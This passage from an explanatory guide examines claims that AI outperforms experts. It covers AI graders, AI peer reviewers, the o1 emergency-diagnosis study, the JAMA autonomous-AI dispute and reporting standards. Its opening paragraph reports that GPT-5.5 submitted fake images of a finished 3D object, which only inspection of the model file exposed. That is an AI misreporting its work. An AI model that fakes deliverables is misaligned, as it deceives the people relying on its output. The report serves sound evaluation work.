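The center also tested AI graders, which it had calibrated on older models. According to 新智元, the graders ranked the newer models roughly correctly but overstated the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. Grading professional work takes many of the same skills as doing it. On one 3D modeling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, and only someone who opened the model file could tell.

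The projects may also be easier to hand over than most work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. A test by their organization, Epoch AI, supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including Fable 5.2, which had scored 41.3% on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

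### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviewers of the same paper often raise different problems, so investigators can't score a review against a list of correct answers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists instead spent 469 hours individually rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

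The researchers ranked the human reviewers of each paper by these ratings, then compared three AI reviewers with the highest- and lowest-rated humans. On a combined measure of all three qualities, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewers 48.2% (P = 0.009). Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the top-rated humans. All three AI reviewers beat the lowest-rated humans on every quality.

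The best-of-many effect makes the top-rated reviewers look better than they are, and its reverse makes the lowest-rated ones look worse. Beating the top-rated reviewers is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5.2's criticisms were better than the average reviewer's by the scientists' standard, while beating the lowest-rated ones is weak evidence of this. It would also be useful to compare GPT-5.2 with the average reviewer directly.

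The result is harder to interpret because the reviews differed in length. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reviewers made 4.2 on average, while the human reviewers, who had no limit, made 8.8. A score based on the share of good criticisms rewards a reviewer who mentions only the most serious problems. If GPT-5.2 and the top-rated humans wrote reviews of average length for their group, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper and the humans about 4.2. An editor who wants to find every serious flaw might prefer the longer human review, while an author with little time might prefer the shorter one.

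The AI reviewers were also told to support each criticism with quotations from the paper or other sources. The human reviewers had written for editors and authors, in some cases years earlier, without knowing that anyone would grade their evidence. The difference in format could also have shown the raters which criticisms came from AI. A fairer test would ask new human reviewers for up to five criticisms in the same format.

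Some of the models may have been trained on the papers. The AI reviewers received the manuscripts from before peer review, but the journals had published the final papers and the human reviews between January 2020 and October 2025. The study also can't show whether AI reviewers would recognize a paper that a journal should reject, because all 82 papers had been accepted.

Results for single reviewers are also weak evidence about panels. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. A second AI reviewer would therefore probably add fewer new points than a second human, even if each AI reviewer's criticisms were better on average.

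### Equivalents of the radiology safeguards

| Safeguard in radiology | Equivalent for long or open-ended tasks |
|---|---|
| All readers judge the same cases | Several experts attempt each task, and some attempt more than one, to separate skill from difficulty |
| Both sides have the same information | Both sides have the same tools and equal limits on whichever resource the claim concerns: time, computing or money |
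| Readers practice on cases that don't count | Experts complete a practice task with the same software |
| Biopsy or follow-up settles the answer | A later event or hidden test data settles it, or experts grade the work without knowing who produced it |
| Developers fix the AI's settings before the test | Organizers choose the AI system, or team of systems, on separate tasks |
| Cases come from ordinary practice | Investigators draw tasks at random from real work and report refusals and unfinished tasks |
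| The analysis allows for variation in readers and cases | The analysis allows for variation in experts, tasks, graders and the AI's runs |

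## Checking a claim that AI outperforms experts

Even a comparison with every safeguard in place can support a much narrower claim than its title suggests. "The AI outperformed experts" could mean that it beat two people on 76 cases or that it provided a better service for a whole country's patients.

### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better than these experts on these cases | Scores for both sides on the same cases, with the same information and a sound reference standard | Whether other experts or cases would reverse the result |
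| Better than experts of this kind on cases of this kind | Enough experts and cases from the groups that the claim names, and a confidence interval that allows for chance in both | Whether the experts do better at work than in a test |
| Better than usual practice | A comparison with what people doing the job decided, with their normal tools, colleagues and time | Whether better decisions change anything for patients |
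| Better for patients or clients | A trial, preferably randomized, that compares the outcomes of a service run by the AI with those of the existing service | Whether the result would hold in another organization |

There is less evidence for the lower rows of the table. Topol (2026), in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, writes that there are almost no real-world data on AI support for diagnosis and treatment decisions, although many physicians already use it.

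An AI system can be better for patients without being a better expert. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under ordinary physician care took more than 56. Patients using the AI may have done better because it could check in with them more often than a clinic can. The reason matters little to patients, but a trial like this is weak evidence that the AI knows more about insulin than a doctor does.

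### Ten questions to ask about a paper

These questions show which claim a study supports. They start with the design, because good statistics can't rescue a comparison with the wrong experts.

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. What does the paper claim, and did the researchers choose the main measure before they saw the results? | "Outperforms doctors", with no mention of which doctors, which task or what margin |
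| 2. Do the experts normally do this job? | Experts from another specialty, a handful of volunteers or no description at all |
| 3. How did the researchers choose the cases? | Famous puzzles, records with unusually clear evidence or unexplained exclusions |
| 4. Did both sides have the same information, tools and time? | A ban on reference works, or unfamiliar software with no practice |
| 5. Could either side have met the cases before? | Public cases older than the model's training cutoff, or settings tuned on the test cases |
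| 6. Who settled the right answers, and what did they know? | The experts under test supplied the votes, or the panel knew no more than they did |
| 7. Does the score reward what the job requires? | A single accuracy figure, with nothing about dangerous misses or false alarms |
| 8. Could the graders tell whose answer they were reading? | No check on blinding, or an AI judge that nobody tested on both sides' answers |
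| 9. Does the confidence interval allow for chance in both experts and cases? | Thousands of answers from a few people, or an interval for each side but none for the difference |
| 10. Does the conclusion match the evidence? | An abstract that leaves out the ties, or that jumps from test scores to patient care |

Almost every study will do badly on at least one of these. A flaw's importance depends on which side it favored and whether it could have produced a gap as large as the one reported. In the MAI-DxO studies, for example, the ban on reference works favored the AI but probably explained only a small part of its lead. A flaw that favored the experts makes a win for the AI more convincing.

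### The o1 study

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Five used written cases. In the sixth, which attracted most of the headlines, o1 and two physicians read the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston teaching hospital. They listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's evaluation and on admission to the hospital.

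According to the abstract, the model "outperformed physician baselines" in all experiments, but the results are more mixed. On five treatment cases, o1-preview, an early version of the model, scored 48 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 to 59. On six diagnostic cases, the median scores were 97% for o1-preview and 74% for the physicians, but the estimated lead was 20 points with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so the lead could be due to chance. In another set of written cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than the physicians listed.

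The "hundreds of physicians" in the abstract worked on the written cases. Only two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine, judged the emergency patients. Kristen Panthagani, a physician training in emergency medicine, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the headlines about emergency doctors were false because the study didn't test any. She also points out that o1 outperformed the internists at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle, but did no better than them at admission, which is part of an internist's job.

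That pattern fits her explanation, but it also fits another. By the time patients were admitted, their records contained much more information, so all the judges found the cases easier and had less room to differ. Emergency doctors might have scored higher than the internists on the arrival records because they are used to working with very little information, or lower because they are trained to list the deadliest possibilities first.

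The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that the researchers picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period, without requiring clear evidence for the diagnosis. One record was unavailable, and the published version has 76 patients. This way of choosing patients is one of the study's strengths, but the researchers sampled only people whom one hospital had admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. The result therefore doesn't cover patients who went home or straight to surgery, or patients at other hospitals.

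**Information.** o1 and the two internists read the same unprocessed text, which makes this experiment more realistic than those with tidy written cases. Brodeur's group acknowledges that text leaves out a lot, such as how distressed a patient looks or sounds. The records also contained other people's work, including a nurse's presumptive diagnosis in the arrival notes and the treating doctors' reasoning in the later ones. Panthagani stresses that o1 did not question or examine anyone or decide which tests to order. The internists didn't either, so this didn't favor o1, but it means the study tested second opinions based on paperwork rather than emergency care.

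The hospital's records were private, so o1 is very unlikely to have trained on them. Another experiment used published journal cases, so the researchers compared o1-preview's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff. Accuracy was 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones. That difference could easily be chance (P = 0.59), but the result doesn't rule out a little contamination.

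Two other internists, both study authors, each read the patient's whole record, including later visits, and then agreed on a final diagnosis, which served as the correct answer. They had far more information than either side did at the time.

**The score.** An answer counted as correct if its list of up to five diagnoses included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it. The cap stopped either side from gaining by guessing more often. But Panthagani argues that the first job in an emergency department is to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them. For chest pain, a good emergency doctor may fill the list with heart attacks and other dangerous causes and leave out the heartburn that the patient turns out to have. She would rather know how often each side missed a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues partly agree, noting that decisions in emergency departments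 often center on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next.

**Grading.** The two internists who had settled the diagnoses also graded the lists. To hide who had written each list, the researchers used software to extract the diagnoses, spell out abbreviations and standardize the format. An emergency physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so they had little opportunity to favor one side. They gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion, so individual scores are uncertain. The written cases had weaker protection against bias, because many of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies.

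### How certain is the 12-point lead?

Brodeur and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for o1's lead in the emergency experiment, but readers can calculate a rough one because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | o1's lead over Physician 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) | 11.8 points (−3.5 to 27.2) |
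| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) | 10.5 points (−4.3 to 25.4) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) | 2.6 points (−10.0 to 15.3) |

These intervals treat the two sides' results as unrelated, but both judged the same patients, so the true intervals are probably narrower. On arrival, for example, the interval would exclude zero if there were no more than 21 patients on whom only one of the two was right. The researchers' own regression analysis found significant differences at the first two stages. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that the difference at admission was not significant. The lead over Physician 2 on arrival was larger, at 17 points, with a rough interval from 2 to 33.

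The choice of physicians adds much more uncertainty. If these two are meant to represent internists in general, the only evidence of how much internists vary is the difference between leads of 11.8 and 17.1 points. With so little evidence, a t-based interval for the average lead runs from about 19 points worse to 48 points better, even before allowing for the choice of patients. A study with about 260 patients would have 80% power to detect a 12-point lead over one particular physician, again treating the results as unrelated, but a claim about internists in general would need more internists too.

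The emergency experiment therefore supports the first claim on the ladder. It only partly supports the second, because the patients were a random sample of a defined group but the two physicians can't represent a profession. It can't show how o1 compares with usual practice, because the researchers didn't score the diagnoses of the emergency doctors who treated these patients. Those doctors' reasoning was in the notes, so grading it in the same way would be an easy next step, although their reasoning might have influenced the later notes that the researchers used to settle the right answer.

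In Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that nobody analyzed where the model fails, for example whether its errors are concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English. o1 missed the diagnosis on arrival in 25 of the 76 patients. News reports described a patient whose lung symptoms it correctly linked to lupus, but a list of the misses would be more useful to a hospital. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh adds that producing a good list of diagnoses is not the same as improving care.

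Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, largely agrees. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the results show the models' diagnostic skill isn't an artifact of written test cases, but don't show that using them would make a difference to patients. o1 is now an old model, and its successors would probably do better on the same records, but a larger lead over the same two internists still wouldn't show how the models compare with emergency doctors.

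### The dispute over the JAMA article

The debate over what such studies prove intensified in August 2026, when JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* It was written by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, and the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. They argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" physicians at five tasks: gathering relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They predict that AI working alone will be ready for some, perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030.

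They go further and argue that a doctor who checks a superior AI will make care worse. According to Medical Economics, they cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on human-AI collaboration. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but reduced accuracy compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. They blame people's tendency to override advice from software they know is more accurate, and doctors' loss of skills they no longer practice.

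The best argument for their position is that many studies, by different groups and on different tasks, mostly point the same way. Any one simulation may be unfair to doctors, but to explain the overall pattern, the flaws would have to be large and favor the AI nearly every time. Physicians with reference materials still trailed MAI-DxO by 47 points on difficult journal cases. Most of the studies the article draws on also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. Critics want evidence from real clinics, but that is hard to get because liability, regulation and payment rules limit how far anyone can test an AI working alone on patients.

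John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied that some of the cited studies were simulations, not the blinded trials that medicine treats as the gold standard, and that some contradict the article's conclusions. His example, according to a summary of a *Wired* report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, was a February 2026 *Nature* article that found most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he also questions whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine.

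The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes Whyte's best argument, which he made on LinkedIn. Emanuel may be right about the tasks, Whyte wrote, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks". An AI could outperform physicians in all five comparisons and still provide worse care, because in a clinic somebody has to notice which task comes next, examine the patient and persuade them to accept the treatment. Each simulation starts after someone has done part of that work. The AMIE studies fit this argument, since AMIE easily outperformed physicians when actors played the patients but showed no clear lead with real patients in a Boston clinic.

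Some details on each side don't hold up. Simulation and blinding are separate issues, and the original AMIE study was simulated but also randomized and blinded. On the other side, the article uses that study as evidence that AI is better at gathering information. Specialists did rate AMIE far higher at drawing out patients' complaints (97% favorable ratings, against 50% for the physicians), but the experiment with the physicians' transcripts, described earlier, suggests that the physicians had gathered what was needed. Another piece of evidence is that OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The difference in case sets is too small to explain that gap, but published cases like these may also have been in the model's training data.

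The argument about mixed teams depends on the argument about AI alone. The meta-analysis found that people reduce accuracy when the AI is better at the task, so it can't show whether the AI is better at caring for patients. Results differ even on test cases. In the earlier studies that supplied the o1 paper's comparison scores, physicians using GPT-4 did about the same on treatment decisions as GPT-4 alone (41% and 42%), but GPT-4 alone did much better on diagnostic cases.

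The article also mixes a claim about the present with a forecast. When challenged, Emanuel said that he and his coauthors were predicting what AI would be like in four years. Given how fast the models have improved, that forecast may well prove right, but it isn't evidence that AI already outperforms physicians. The published evidence mostly supports the lower two claims on the ladder, and the insulin trial is a rare exception.

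In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the article criticizes, agrees that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, which many people had thought only doctors could do. He disagrees about how much that leaves for doctors, because he expects patients to keep valuing what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and treatment. No accuracy study can settle that disagreement. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which traditionally separates the process of care, including a correct diagnosis, from its outcome.

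The Khoslas have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI health company that Neal Khosla runs. Emanuel is a partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the article cites and how it describes them, but they don't make the studies wrong. The American Medical Association represents people whose jobs are at stake, so it has an interest too.

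A trial could settle much of the dispute if it randomly assigned patients with a common condition to a physician, an AI with emergency backup, or both, and compared their health afterward. Axios reports that the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper in August that considers assessing generative AI devices in much the same way as physicians. Doctors don't need a randomized trial before they can practice, but they must pass exams and then treat patients for years under supervision. An AI that did the same would produce the missing evidence from ordinary practice, if someone recorded its mistakes and its supervisors' mistakes in the same way.

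### Testing more than accuracy

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight recent comparisons of AI with physicians and the main limitation of each. Most of the comparisons used simulated or written cases. The comment concludes, much as Rodman does, that the studies show rapid progress in clinical reasoning but don't establish that AI is safe or effective in patient care.

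The comment also reviews nine benchmarks of abilities the comparisons tend to leave out, such as interpreting images, carrying out orders in electronic records and avoiding harm. This implies that a fair test of medical superintelligence would need several parts, since a system can do very well on one and badly on another. For example, a model that gets nearly everything right on multiple-choice exams may still do poorly on SCT-Bench, which has 750 questions about how new, possibly conflicting information should change a diagnosis or treatment plan.

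NOHARM tests 31 language models on 100 real consultations in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety scores were only moderately related to their scores on other benchmarks, so accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring harm. The 22.2% figure alone doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than physicians, whose advice on the same consultations might also have caused harm. Showing that either is safer requires measuring both harm rates on the same cases.

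### Reporting standards and wording

Reporting standards make unfair comparisons easier to spot, though they can't make a comparison fair. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, covers how researchers selected patients and chose thresholds and the sample size, what clinical information the people interpreting the test had, and how precise the estimates are. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension, adds items on data, on the AI system and its evaluation, and on fairness between groups of patients. When a study compares AI with experts, the experts' judgments are in effect a second test, so the paper should report the same details for them. Describing the experts only as "board-certified physicians" is not enough, even if the paper gives the AI's threshold and training data.

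Under STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, who they were, and the conditions they worked under. Developers without a human baseline should explain why.

Both standards cover what authors disclose but not how strongly they may word a win. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* comes closer to addressing wording because it calls for specific claims. In practice, a good claim specifies the version of the AI system, the experts, the cases, the task, and the size of the difference with its uncertainty interval. Authors should reserve "superhuman" for systems that have beaten the best experts. Brodeur's group used the word in the preprint's title but dropped it from the version in *Science*.

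A more accurate headline for the emergency experiment would have been "AI names the diagnosis from triage notes more often than two internists". Panthagani reports that NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines after the criticism. According to The Medical Republic, the JAMA article was an opinion piece, but the journal's press release called it a "peer-reviewed study", and *Forbes* then described it as new research.
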